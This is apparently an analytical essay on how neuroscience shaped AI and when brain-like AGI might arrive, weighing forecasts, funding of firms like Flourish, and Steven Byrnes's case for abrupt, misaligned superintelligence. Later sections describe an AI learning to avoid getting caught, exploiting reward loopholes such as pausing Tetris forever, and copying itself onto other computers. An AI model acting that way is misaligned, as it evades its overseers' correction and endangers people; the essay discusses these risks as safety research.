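Biology influenced convolutional networks, but only loosely. The Neocognitron and its successors drew on Hubel and Wiesel's recordings, but Gershman points out that they also assumed every unit in a layer detects the same feature in a patch of the same size, which the recordings contradicted. Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 paper reported cells whose patches ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field and had differently shaped regions of excitation and inhibition. Engineers improved the biological layout by making it uniform, which was less accurate but allowed units to share weights.

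**Temporal-difference learning.** This method, which is central to much of reinforcement learning, adjusts a prediction of future reward whenever a later prediction or an actual reward disagrees with it:

δ = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)
V(now) ← V(now) + α · δ

V is the predicted future reward, r is the reward just received, γ sets the weight given to later rewards, and α is the learning rate. Suppose a bell always comes before food with a reward of 1, and γ is 1. At first the bell predicts nothing, so the food produces an error δ of 1, and the prediction at the bell rises. After many repetitions the bell predicts 1, so the food produces no error. The bell now produces an error of 1, because nothing predicted it. If the food then fails to arrive, the error is −1.

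In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire in much this pattern. This is one of the best matches between AI and the brain, but researchers noticed it about a decade after Richard Sutton developed the algorithm. Psychology influenced the work earlier, since Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto wanted to explain how animals learn. But Gershman doubts that the animal data led them to the algorithm. Their 1981 paper and their 1990 chapter on conditioning drew on largely the same experiments, and only the chapter used temporal differences. In between, they had worked out the mathematical structure of the problem.

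Long-Ji Lin introduced experience replay to reinforcement learning in the early 1990s. The method stores each experience and trains on it repeatedly in order to learn more from it. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in the rat hippocampus that had been active together during the day were active together again during sleep. DeepMind used experience replay in its 2015 Atari-playing program and called the method biologically inspired. Findings about the brain may have encouraged DeepMind to use it, but Lin already had a practical reason for it before the best-known recordings appeared.

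**Attention.** Hassabis and his co-authors connect some image networks to the way people look at one part of a scene at a time. The attention in transformers has a weaker connection to neuroscience. It descends from a 2014 translation system by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, who wanted their network to draw on the most relevant words in a sentence instead of squeezing the whole sentence into one fixed list of numbers. Bahdanau recalled thinking about how his own eyes moved between two texts when he translated at school. This influence came from human behaviour rather than from any discovery about neurons.

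These histories don't support the strongest claims for neuroscience, but they don't show that studying the brain was useless either. Gershman argues that researchers can't find a principle just by looking at neural data, because they need a theory to know what to look for. Orville Wright made nearly the same point in his remark about magicians. Neuroscientists took information theory and much of their mathematics from other fields. Gershman therefore suggests looking for convergence instead of inspiration. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, that is a useful sign in its favour, though not proof.

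### Do trained networks become more like brains?

If good solutions to a problem are rare, engineers and evolution should often arrive at the same ones. Neuroscientists have tested this idea most thoroughly in vision. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) say they are interested in deep networks as theories of the brain because the networks learn their computations from experience.

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues at MIT compared many image networks with recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of monkeys. The better a network was at naming objects, the better it predicted how individual IT neurons would respond to new pictures. Their best network accounted for about half of the explainable variation in those responses, although they had not trained its layers on neural data. A lower layer of the network best matched V4, an earlier visual area. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte found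 a similar link between performance and likeness to the brain that year.

In 2023, however, Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that newer networks had become worse at predicting IT responses as their ImageNet accuracy rose. Maps of activity in the monkeys' brains suggested that the most accurate networks relied on different features of the pictures than the monkeys did. ImageNet may be part of the reason, since more than a hundred of its thousand classes are dog breeds, which monkeys have no need to tell apart.

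In a larger study, Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf evaluated more than 600 networks trained under controlled conditions. They reported in 2024 that as networks grew, their behaviour kept becoming more like people's, including their mistakes, while their match to neural activity levelled off rather than declining. The two studies used different networks and measurements, but both suggest that making networks better at classifying photographs no longer makes them much more like the visual cortex.

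Language models show a similar pattern. In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues followed models through training and found that the models came to match activity in the brain's language areas mainly while learning the rules of language. The link between how well the models predicted words and how closely they matched brain activity weakened once they predicted words better than people do.

Even a good match between a network and the brain is limited evidence of a shared mechanism. Researchers usually fit a combination of a network's units to each neuron, as in Brain-Score, so the two systems can match without being built alike. The historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". Gershman notes that even recent models predict activity in the early visual cortex only slightly better than an untrained network does.

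The pattern fits the idea that brains and networks share some general solutions, which a network must find to become fairly good at seeing. Beyond that point, a network can become more accurate without becoming more like the brain, as aircraft became faster without becoming more like birds. Linsley's team could restore some of the likeness by training networks to rely on the same parts of a picture that people do. That extra training would be worthwhile for an engineer who wants a machine to see as people do, but it isn't necessary just to get the right label.

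## What the record implies about whether and when brain-like AGI is possible

Brain-like AGI is AGI that uses the brain's main learning and motivation algorithms without copying any individual brain. Decades of attempts to build it have failed. These failures are very weak evidence that it is impossible and only a rough guide to when it might be built. They are much better evidence that another route to AGI is ahead.

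### Whether it is possible

Failure is a sign of impossibility only if success would have been likely by now in a world where brain-like AGI is possible. If it is impossible, failure was certain. If it is possible but depends on an algorithm that nobody has found, failure was still very likely, perhaps 80%. Dividing the two probabilities gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours impossibility:

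P(no success so far, if impossible) / P(no success so far, if possible) = 1 / 0.8 = 1.25

Suppose someone initially put the chance that brain-like AGI was impossible at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1.25 raises the chance to about 12%. Even if researchers had a 50% chance of building it by now if it were possible, the 10% would rise only to 18%.

The 80% figure is a guess, and it may be too low. For most of the period, researchers had neither a brain-plausible learning rule that worked on hard tasks nor a computer that could run a human lifetime of learning.

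The brain is strong evidence that brain-like AGI is possible, because its algorithms already produce general intelligence in living tissue. A sceptic has to name something that tissue provides and a computer can't, such as a body. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, answers this objection in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announces the 2026 revision of his 2022 series of posts. He argues that if intelligence needs a body or hormones, programmers can supply a virtual body, a robot or simulated hormones. He doubts that a whole body matters much, since Christopher Nolan, who had quadriplegia all his life, became an acclaimed author and poet. But Nolan could see and hear, so his case does not show what a mind could learn with no body at all.

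In *Two Subsystems*, the third post of the series, Byrnes (2026) calls brain-like AGI definitely possible "and thus almost certain to be invented sooner or later". The first half of that claim is well supported, but the second doesn't follow from it. The algorithm might take centuries to find, or people might stop looking because another kind of AI could already do the same work.

### A base rate for the next ten years

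One way to turn past failure into a forecast is Laplace's rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used in the eighteenth century to estimate the chance that the sun would rise the next day. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and starts by assuming that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all those values:

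∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 1)

Dividing the chance of n + m failures by the chance of n failures gives the probability that a run of n failures will continue for another m years:

P(no success in the next m years) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 40 years without success, the chance of success in the next ten is 1 − 41/51, or about 20%.

This assumes that researchers do the same amount of work every year. If they do as much in the next ten years as in the previous 40, m becomes 40 and the chance rises to 1 − 41/81, or about 49%. Steady growth of just under 7% a year, over the past 40 years and the next ten, would be enough to produce that much work.

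The start date matters too:

| Start of the count | Years without success by 2026 | Chance in the next ten years, steady effort | Chance if those years match all earlier effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943, McCulloch and Pitts's model neuron | 83 | 11% | 50% |
| 1976, adaptive resonance theory | 50 | 16% | 50% |
| 1986, first connectome | 40 | 20% | 49% |
| 2005, start of the Blue Brain Project | 21 | 31% | 49% |
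| 2018, first ImageNet test of brain-plausible rules | 8 | 53% | 47% |

With steady effort, the forecast ranges from 11% to 53%, depending on the start date. One could reasonably start in 2018, when a brain-plausible learning rule first did well on ImageNet. But a forecast based on eight years depends mostly on the forecasting rule's starting assumption that a new field has an even chance of success in its first year. If effort grows fast enough to equal all previous effort, the start date hardly matters.

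It is also unclear what counts as an attempt. The large brain simulations probably shouldn't count, because their builders did not design them to perform tasks. If each of the 84 cognitive architectures in Kotseruba and Tsotsos's survey was a failed attempt, the rule gives about an 11% chance that at least one of the next ten projects will succeed. If the count includes only companies that set out to build general intelligence from the principles of the cortex, there are at least two earlier cases, Numenta and Vicarious. With just those two, the rule gives the next such company a 25% chance, but an estimate based on two cases is very unreliable.

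The rule also doesn't account for partial progress. In 2011, 53 years after Rosenblatt's perceptron, it would have given neural networks a 16% chance of a major breakthrough within ten years. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition the next year. One case can't refute a 16% forecast, but someone who knew how quickly graphics cards and labelled datasets were improving had good reason to give a higher probability. The 20% figure for brain-like AGI is also only a starting point, and more specific arguments about the brain could change it a lot.

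### How much of the brain researchers must understand

Byrnes expects success sooner mainly because he thinks most of neuroscience is unnecessary for building brain-like AGI. In *“Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” Series Just Finished* (2022), he argues that understanding the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI is dramatically easier than understanding the brain. He compares the easier task to knowing how to train a convolutional network, which an engineer can do without knowing what any particular unit will learn to detect.

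Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing nothing and learns during the animal's life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that evolution built, and it supplies the rewards and drives that direct the learning. He expects the whole system to be a not-yet-invented variety of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to plan for reward.

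Some evidence suggests that the cortex does learn by a general procedure. In experiments on newborn ferrets, Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT rerouted signals from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells in the auditory cortex then came to respond to lines at particular angles, much as cells in the visual cortex do.

Byrnes thinks an AGI would need only a few features of the Steering Subsystem. One is curiosity, which has helped programs play Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are too rare to find by chance. A system with only curiosity might study the patterns of clouds forever, so he adds a drive to pay attention to people and their language. Part of that drive would need only a program that can tell speech from other sounds, which is trivial to build with today's tools. He leaves out social instincts such as sympathy and guilt, arguing that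 high-functioning sociopaths have very different ones and can still understand science and carry out elaborate plans.

He is unsure how long this part would take. A competent researcher might get it right after a couple of tries, or it might prove very hard. Once the complete algorithm exists, he expects debugging, scaling and training to take only a couple more years.

Byrnes forecasts that superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, between 2031 and 2051, but he holds this loosely and says it could come sooner or later. Assuming 40 years of failure so far, Laplace's rule gives a 27% chance of success in that window if effort is constant, and 52% if it keeps growing by just under 7% a year. His forecast therefore requires a faster pace than the present one, but not an extraordinary acceleration.

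The couple of years he allows for scaling looks optimistic for a brain-like method. Equilibrium propagation took nine years to get from publication to ImageNet, and convolutional networks trained by backpropagation took more than twenty to get from postal codes to AlexNet. The transformer took only three years to get from its introduction in 2017 to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters. But the transformer worked well on translation from the start and suited the available hardware. A brain-like algorithm would probably need both advantages to scale as quickly.

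A deeper objection is to the claim that the cortex starts out knowing nothing. Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, to disagree strongly, because they think evolution built specific abilities into the cortex. He counts Randall O'Reilly, Dileep George and Jeff Hawkins, who led the development of HTM, as likely allies. If his opponents are right, researchers would have to discover much more innate structure, or make up for it by training on far more data than a child gets. Either could push the date well beyond 2051.

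Hawkins concentrates on the neocortex. Byrnes reports that Hawkins accepts a similar division of the brain, sees his own work as a step towards AGI, and has little interest in designing the other subsystem. But Hawkins himself says the neocortex has "no goals or values" by itself, so a working AGI would need something else to give it goals. Hawkins has been trying to turn his theory of the cortex into working software since he co-founded Numenta in 2005. Byrnes says the length of the path from this work to AGI is unknown.

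The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone puts more weight on what evolution supplied. He writes in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* that since 2016 he has suspected that the brain has many highly specific cost functions, the scores a learner tries to improve. Different functions might train different parts of the cortex, so an animal learns exactly what it needs for its way of life. A language model, by contrast, begins with one very general cost function, which measures how well it predicts the next word.

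If what's missing is a better set of scores, engineers might not need new neurons or a new learning rule. They could add the scores to an ordinary deep network and train it by backpropagation. That network might learn from much less data, and it would be hard to say whether to credit brain-like AI or deep learning.

### Whether another kind of AI will get there first

The record is most informative about which route is ahead. Since 2012 deep learning has gone from sorting photographs to doing advanced mathematics, while no brain-based system has become broadly capable. Many people expect language models and their successors to reach AGI without any new knowledge of the brain. Daniel Kokotajlo, who made the argument about birds and complexity, wrote a detailed scenario of this kind, *AI 2027*, with four co-authors in 2025. In it, companies automate programming and then AI research during 2027,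 and superintelligence follows around the end of that year. The group has since revised its dates more than once.

In a talk published as *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, Byrnes said we are "very likely to wind up with" brain-like AGI, and in his 2026 revision he still maintains that language models are not AGI. He gives the example of founding a company and growing it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, with no human help. People can do this, but he thinks current models fall far short. He also argues that humans invented language from nothing, whereas a language model can't produce language unless its training data already contain it.

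Byrnes's explanation is that language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text, which limits how far they can go beyond what people have already worked out. This describes earlier models better than current ones, which developers also train by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Since he wrote, GPT-6 Astra has done well on unfamiliar interactive environments and advanced mathematics. He could reply that these are still short tasks that people set. No model released this year could yet have passed a test that takes several years, so his company example remains open.

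Language models might also speed up neuroscience, so that brain-like AGI comes second but soon. Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology, including neuroscience, into 5 to 10 years. If the next decade produced as much brain research as a century would at the present rate, Laplace's rule would give a 71% chance of success in that decade instead of 20%.

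Better AI could remove most of the labour of mapping a brain's connections. Software traced most of the female fly's 139,255 neurons, but people still spent about 33 years of full-time work correcting its mistakes. At the same rate per neuron, a mouse brain with 70 million neurons would take more than 16,000 years. Researchers would also need experiments on living animals to find out how synapses change, and better AI could not make those animals learn faster. CerebroSim's builders kept its synapses fixed because they lacked this evidence.

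An AI system that could do a century of neuroscience in ten years would already be close to AGI, or past it. Using AI to speed up neuroscience therefore makes early brain-like AGI more plausible, but does not make it likely to arrive before other kinds of AGI.

### Flourish and similar companies

Investors have recently put far more money into brain-based AI than earlier companies in the field had raised. The largest recent example is Flourish, which reportedly raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*). Bloomberg had reported the same valuation in April, while talks were under way (*Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation*, 2026). Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, provided about a fifth of the money. Other investors included Lux Capital and GV, Alphabet's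 venture capital company.

Neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and former Amazon executive Rob Williams founded Flourish in 2025. The company plans to use electron microscopes in its own laboratory to study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that may be a basic unit of processing in the cortex. It wants to use its findings to design AI that needs much less power and keeps learning while in use. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years, roughly the early end of Byrnes's range, and plans to release a continuously learning model for consumer devices before then.

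The power target is less ambitious than the comparison with a brain suggests. Flourish states that a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain, which would put the card at about 600 watts, and aims to cut this by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold cut would leave 60 watts, three times what a brain uses. These figures don't account for how much work the card and the brain do.

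Its goal for learning is bolder. WIRED Japan's *ジェフ・ベゾスが出資、「知能のアルゴリズム」を探す大胆な挑戦* reports that the company is developing a system called Cortex AI, meant to match the human brain in computing ability, learning efficiency and power use. In the article, Reardon says a baby picks up English after hearing only about 200,000 words. By the estimate BabyLM's organisers use, a child hears that many within five weeks, so Reardon's figure is far too low, though children still need far fewer words than a language model does.

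Flourish has published no results that would show whether its approach works. While it was raising the money, The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* noted that the company had shown no working model, benchmark score or product, and concluded that investors were paying for the founder, the team and the importance of the problem. The best public evidence for designs based on connectomes still comes from small tasks, such as those Cho and colleagues gave a network with a fly's wiring.

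Earlier companies made similar bets with less money. Dileep George co-founded two of them, Numenta with Hawkins and Donna Dubinsky and later Vicarious with Scott Phoenix, as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dileep George* recounts. Bezos also invested in Vicarious. Neither company produced a generally capable system, although Hawkins's research continues in the Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that publishes its code.

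Flapping Airplanes, founded in late 2025, has raised more than Flourish. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that it raised $1 billion in October 2026 to train AI with less data and computing power, and that its value had quadrupled since January. Lux Capital co-led that investment as well. The company shares Flourish's interest in efficient learning, but a method can use less data without resembling a brain, as the winning BabyLM entries did. If Flapping Airplanes succeeds with such a method, it will weaken one of the main commercial reasons for building brain-like AGI.

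## The risk that brain-like AGI arrives abruptly

Whenever brain-like AGI arrives, people may get very little warning. Steven Byrnes makes the fullest case for this in *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"* (2025). He expects a small group to find the brain algorithm that AI still lacks, and to progress from seemingly irrelevant systems to superintelligence within about two years. Superintelligence here means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. If he is right, the weak results of today's brain-based systems offer little reassurance, because such systems would look weak until shortly before they became dangerous.

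### The argument and its numbers

Byrnes's argument has five steps:

1. The cortex runs one fairly simple learning algorithm. Byrnes describes it as 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers, that start out with random connections. He points out that the plan for the whole brain has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, and that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. The same brain design later invented farming, science and rockets.
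2. Nobody knows that algorithm yet. Dozens of theories about the six layers contradict one another. Anyone with a complete and correct theory could write a program that sees, talks and reasons, but the existing simulations are toys.
3. Incomplete versions look unimpressive. A language model gains useful abilities early by imitating human text. A brain-like system would have to work its way up from nothing, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Language models have also raised the standard for what impresses people.
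4. Enough computing power already exists.
5. Once a system does impress people, little work remains. Its developers could add neurons, run it faster and make copies that share what they learn. If they got stuck, they could look for tricks in about 100,000 neuroscience papers that would suddenly make sense.

The conclusion doesn't depend on AI improving its own design. A million cooperating copies of a human-level system, each running 100 times faster than a person, would already count as superintelligent.

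| | Byrnes's estimate | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for one system with human ability and speed | One gaming graphics card | About one H100, on the central estimate of the brain's computing power |
| Computation for training | A thousandth of what large language models used in 2022 | 10²⁴ FLOP for 30 years of human learning, on the same estimate |
| Work between the first impressive system and superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years | Millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, by Byrnes's reckoning |
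| Calendar time for that work | 0 to 2 years | Five years from the first large language models to GPT-4 |
| Groups able to train such a system | Tens of thousands | A handful of very large companies |

Byrnes calls the hardware figure a guess. He expects that researchers would use at least ten H100s and finish a training run in perhaps a couple of weeks. GPT-4, his example of a model from 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the arithmetic roughly works:

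2 × 10²⁵ FLOP / 1,000 = 2 × 10²² FLOP
2 × 10²² FLOP / (10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or 23 days

But 2 × 10²² FLOP is near the bottom of the range for a human lifetime. The central estimate would take the same ten chips more than three years to compute. The chips would also have only 800 gigabytes of memory, less than a hundredth of what is needed to store the brain's synapses. Byrnes's figures therefore assume that the cortical algorithm can do without most of what the brain stores and computes, which may be true but can't be checked until someone finds the algorithm.

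### How the two subsystems work together

Byrnes fears such a system because of how he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. He thinks the first makes up about 96% of the brain's volume, but that the second determines which goals the first learns.

When a child touches a hot stove, the pain signal travels along innate pathways to the Steering Subsystem, which sends out a negative reward. The Learning Subsystem then learns to predict a bad result from similar actions. The next time the child thinks of grabbing a hot pot, the predicted reward falls before the hand moves, while a plan that includes oven gloves scores better. Engineers call this an actor-critic design, in which an actor proposes plans and a critic predicts how much reward each will bring.

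Rewarding kindness is much harder because no nerve signals that a friend is sad. The cortex has to learn the idea of a sad friend, and the learned pattern is in different neurons in every person, so evolution could not wire a reward directly to it. Most people care about sad friends anyway, and Byrnes has spent years trying to work out how the Steering Subsystem produces this concern.

In a brain-like AGI, programmers would replace the Steering Subsystem with a reward function, the part of the code that scores what happens. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that nobody knows how to write one that would stop the AGI from trying to kill everyone.

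### Why he expects misalignment by default

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Byrnes thinks today's language models mostly avoid the worst forms of this because they learn by imitation. If people write something helpful in a certain situation, training on their text makes the model write the same thing in that situation, so it picks up human habits and manners along with human abilities.

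He illustrates how much imitation contributes with made-up odds that a model will write a correct proof for a hard mathematical problem. The odds are 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after the model has learned to predict text, and 30% after reinforcement learning. One bit is a doubling of the odds of success, so:

predicting text: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156 bits
all later training: log₂(0.3 / 10⁻³) ≈ 8 bits

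With these numbers, imitation supplies about 95% of the improvement. The later training mostly selects among things the model could already do.

A brain-like system would learn from other people differently. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but it would not start to care about queues or the man unless its reward function led it to. Byrnes compares this outlook to that of a sociopath, who may understand other people well but see them only as means to an end.

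Byrnes argues that rewarding good behaviour and punishing bad behaviour may not work, because developers can only punish what they notice, so the system could just as easily learn not to get caught. Reward functions also have loopholes. One program that learned to play Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. Because the critic only predicts reward, it can also misjudge a plan unlike anything the system has tried. The real reward will correct the critic afterwards, but that is too late if the system has already copied itself onto other computers.

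A commenter on the first post replied that a truly brain-like AI could be altruistic for the same reason some people are. Byrnes agrees. He guesses that the human genome encodes compassion and respect for norms in the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, and he is trying to find out what they are. He is more hopeful about this than Eliezer Yudkowsky, who prominently argues that AI will probably destroy humanity, because programmers can choose an AI's drives directly.

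His argument gives good reason to distrust a powerful learner with a crude reward function. It gives weaker reason to expect that developers will build one, because that depends on what they know by then and whether they can combine brain-like learning with imitation. The evidence from existing systems is also mostly from programs far simpler than the one he describes.

### Whether someone would have found it already

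Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has long argued that large, sudden jumps are rare in technologies that people have strong reasons to improve. If a much better kind of AI were within reach of a small group, someone would probably have found a worse version of it first and made money from it.

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for such jumps in 38 historical trends. It counted a jump as large if it delivered more than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate all at once. Ten events clearly passed this test, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and a new superconductor in 1987. On average, a trend had about 0.001 large jumps a year, which gives:

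0.001 × 10 years = 1%
0.001 × 25 years = 2.5%

The researchers chose many of the trends because they suspected a jump, so the rate for an ordinary technology is probably lower. These percentages are a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about a technology. Byrnes's specific claims about the cortex can justify higher estimates, but they would have to be strong to make an outcome that starts at 2.5% the most likely one.

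In *Foom & Doom 1*, he concedes that such breakthroughs are rare but offers a few examples, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably nuclear chain reactions. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that remains unsolved even though solving it would bring a million dollars and lasting fame. Its proof might still turn out to be short, so the example is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a simple idea must be easy to find. The suitcase is a poor comparison, because few people were looking for a better one, while thousands of researchers are looking for better AI.

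Nuclear weapons are the most instructive case. AI Impacts found that they brought roughly 7,000 years' worth of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive, but no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Similarly, brain-like AGI could greatly increase how much a system learns from each example while improving much less on what the best language models can do. That second improvement would be smaller if language models were better by the time it arrived.

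### Whether useful versions would come first

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, posted the most detailed reply under Byrnes's essay. He expects developers to find a weaker version of the new method first and combine it with language models. At that stage it might need 1,000 times as much computation as a brain, so it would appear in a large data centre. He thinks someone with far more hardware would have automated big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

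Byrnes doubts that imitation would mix well with brain-like learning. He imagines giving Alice a brain module that makes her repeat whatever she hears Bob say. The module would probably hinder her understanding, since she learns more by asking Bob what he means. Greenblatt answers that the system only has to benefit from human data somehow, even if a brain couldn't use the data that way. Developers such as the SpikingBrain team have already combined brain-inspired parts with trained language models. Spikes are a much smaller change than a new learning algorithm, but the example shows how readily developers reuse what a language model has learned.

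The two also disagree about Go. Byrnes uses AlphaZero to argue that reaching human level takes most of the work and going beyond it takes little. Greenblatt replies that Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range. Even in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, he estimates that it took 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from a skilled player, 2 standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one, at 7.5. For AI in general he expects slower gains, of about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase once systems match the best people. Applying that rate to the whole distance gives:

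(7.5 − 2) / 1.2 ≈ 4.6 tenfold increases, or about 40,000 times as much computation

If reaching a skilled human level took 2 × 10²² FLOP, the superhuman system would need about 8 × 10²⁶, more than xAI used to train Grok 4. No group in a basement could do that much computation. But the calculation assumes that the algorithm stops improving, and Byrnes expects much of the advantage to come from speed and the number of copies rather than from a better-trained individual.

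Christiano states the general principle that there will be very powerful AI before there is incredibly powerful AI. Yudkowsky replies that this can be true and still give no useful warning, because the intermediate stage may be brief. For example, the first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did.

Whether AI has a threshold like that depends on how many separate ideas the brain uses. Another commenter suggested there might be 20, each hard to discover and able to make a system somewhat smarter. Evolution works in small steps, so each idea must have been useful when it first appeared. Someone else pointed out that copying a finished machine is different. The modern steam engine developed gradually from cruder ones, but a person who copies its parts one by one may have nothing that works until the last part is in place.

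Byrnes accepts that brain-like AGI may have many parts, but he maintains that a system missing any essential one would do nothing that language models can't already do, and so would not impress anyone. This makes his prediction partly true by definition. If "impressive" means better than the best language model, the threshold for impressive moves closer to superintelligence every year, and a short time between the two becomes less surprising.

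One commenter put the chance of the basement scenario at about 3%, defining it as a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s going from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks. They gave a 10% chance to a less extreme event, a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research. Byrnes's scenario allows up to two years, so rejecting the two-week version doesn't rule it out.

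### Engineering, training time and experiments

Byrnes asks his critics to name what would slow progress after the first impressive results. Greenblatt names efficiency. A modern language model also has a simple core that a 30-page guide could explain, yet researchers needed years to develop it into current models. The slow progress of equilibrium propagation supports Greenblatt. In 2026 Byrnes answered that language models needed a long series of improvements largely because they depend on enormous data and computing power, and that a brain-like system would not share this dependence.

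Training time could also slow the arrival of brain-like AGI. Fitting 20 years of human experience into two weeks means running about 520 times faster than real time. Byrnes expects this speedup to come from faster chips, learning from many experiences in parallel and cutting out the time that people waste. Parallel learning is routine in deep learning, but it is unclear how well it would suit an algorithm in which each experience changes what the system does next.

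Physical experiments are harder to speed up. A commenter noted that game-playing programs could fail millions of times without consequence and always received a score, which is rarely true outside games. Byrnes grants that a new superintelligence would not know everything, but he expects it to master a subject such as cryptocurrency in about a day by reading and trying out code. That is plausible for subjects that exist mostly as text and software, but a drug trial or a new chip factory would still take months or years, however quickly the designer thinks. These delays limit what a superintelligence could do in its first weeks more than how suddenly one could appear.

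### Whether the cortex is uniform

The idea that the whole cortex runs one algorithm goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who proposed in 1978 that cortical regions do different things mainly because they have different inputs and outputs. The rewired ferrets described earlier are among the best evidence for it, since their auditory cortex learned to respond to lines. But its map of orientations was less orderly than the one in normal visual cortex, so the two regions were not fully interchangeable.

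The anatomical evidence that the cortex is uniform is also mixed. Most of the cortex has the same six layers, but their thickness and cell types vary from region to region, and the number of neurons beneath a square millimetre of cortical surface varies about threefold among primate species. In 2014 Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued in *Science* that the cortex probably uses a varied set of elementary computations instead of a single one repeated everywhere.

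Byrnes says only that the cortex is "more-or-less" uniform, and regional differences could be different settings of one algorithm. His fallback argument is that the genome is small, but this only loosely limits how complex the algorithm can be. One commenter estimated that about a megabyte of the genome codes for the brain. At 40 characters a line, a program of that size would have about 25,000 lines, easily enough for 20 separate ideas.

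Other commenters doubted that the key to brain-like AGI is in the cortex. One, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, thought the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, which is to build a large predictive model, and that language models mainly lack the brain's other parts. Another cited Beren Millidge, a researcher on predictive coding, who has written that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If they are right, brain-like AGI might be a language model with some additions, and progress towards it would probably look gradual. Whether they are right matters more to Byrnes's argument than any of his numbers, but the evidence is too weak to settle it.

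### What capable AI agents change

By early 2026, language-model agents could write large pieces of software with little supervision. In an interview at that time, Byrnes said he had never had a firm view on how far they would get, but would have guessed too low if forced to guess earlier. He also stopped predicting that language models would "plateau", since they might keep improving at many things without ever matching people at others.

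Byrnes's main conclusion stayed the same. He proposed a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend thousands of years in a sealed box with a virtual world and no new human data. People in a similar position invented language, mathematics and technology. He thinks the models couldn't do the same because they can't keep rebuilding their own knowledge, building new concepts on other new concepts. If someone found a way for them to do this, the models would need a standard for deciding which changes to keep. Byrnes expects that standard to be success at reaching goals, which would gradually wear away the good behaviour they had learned from people. When asked for the probability that AI ends in disaster, he reluctantly said 90%.

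The interviewer had moved in the other direction. He still expected superintelligence to be dangerous, but using coding agents that did what he asked and then stopped had made it easier for him to imagine a few good years first. Such agents are evidence against the old worry that any capable AI would pursue even a small task ruthlessly, but they are much weaker evidence about a system that learns mainly from reward.

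AI systems capable of doing research could make brain-like AGI arrive more abruptly. Thirty person-years of work would take 1,000 of these systems about 11 days if they were as productive as people and could divide the work perfectly. Training runs would then limit the speed of progress, and ten consecutive two-week runs would take about five months. The companies that own such systems also own large data centres. The computation used to train Grok 4 would be enough for 25,000 runs of the size Byrnes expects.

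AI systems that do research could also make the arrival of brain-like AGI less abrupt. Systems good enough to discover the cortical algorithm would already have changed the world a great deal, so the discovery wouldn't surprise anyone in quite the way Byrnes describes. They would probably find and use half-working versions of the algorithm sooner, and they could also work on safety. Byrnes doubts that their safety work would help much. He expects language models to remain research tools, like search engines, and he thinks that by the time brain-like systems could help with alignment, they would find it much easier to build a superintelligence than to make one safe.

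### The dispute over publication

If a small group could finish building brain-like AGI, then what other researchers publish matters. Byrnes thinks progress toward it comes from researchers who test new learning algorithms on toy problems and post their papers and code online. He hopes they fail until there is a good safety plan. He publishes his own work on social drives and reward functions, but when the interviewer asked how a better learning algorithm might work, he declined to go into detail because he thinks the world isn't ready for it.

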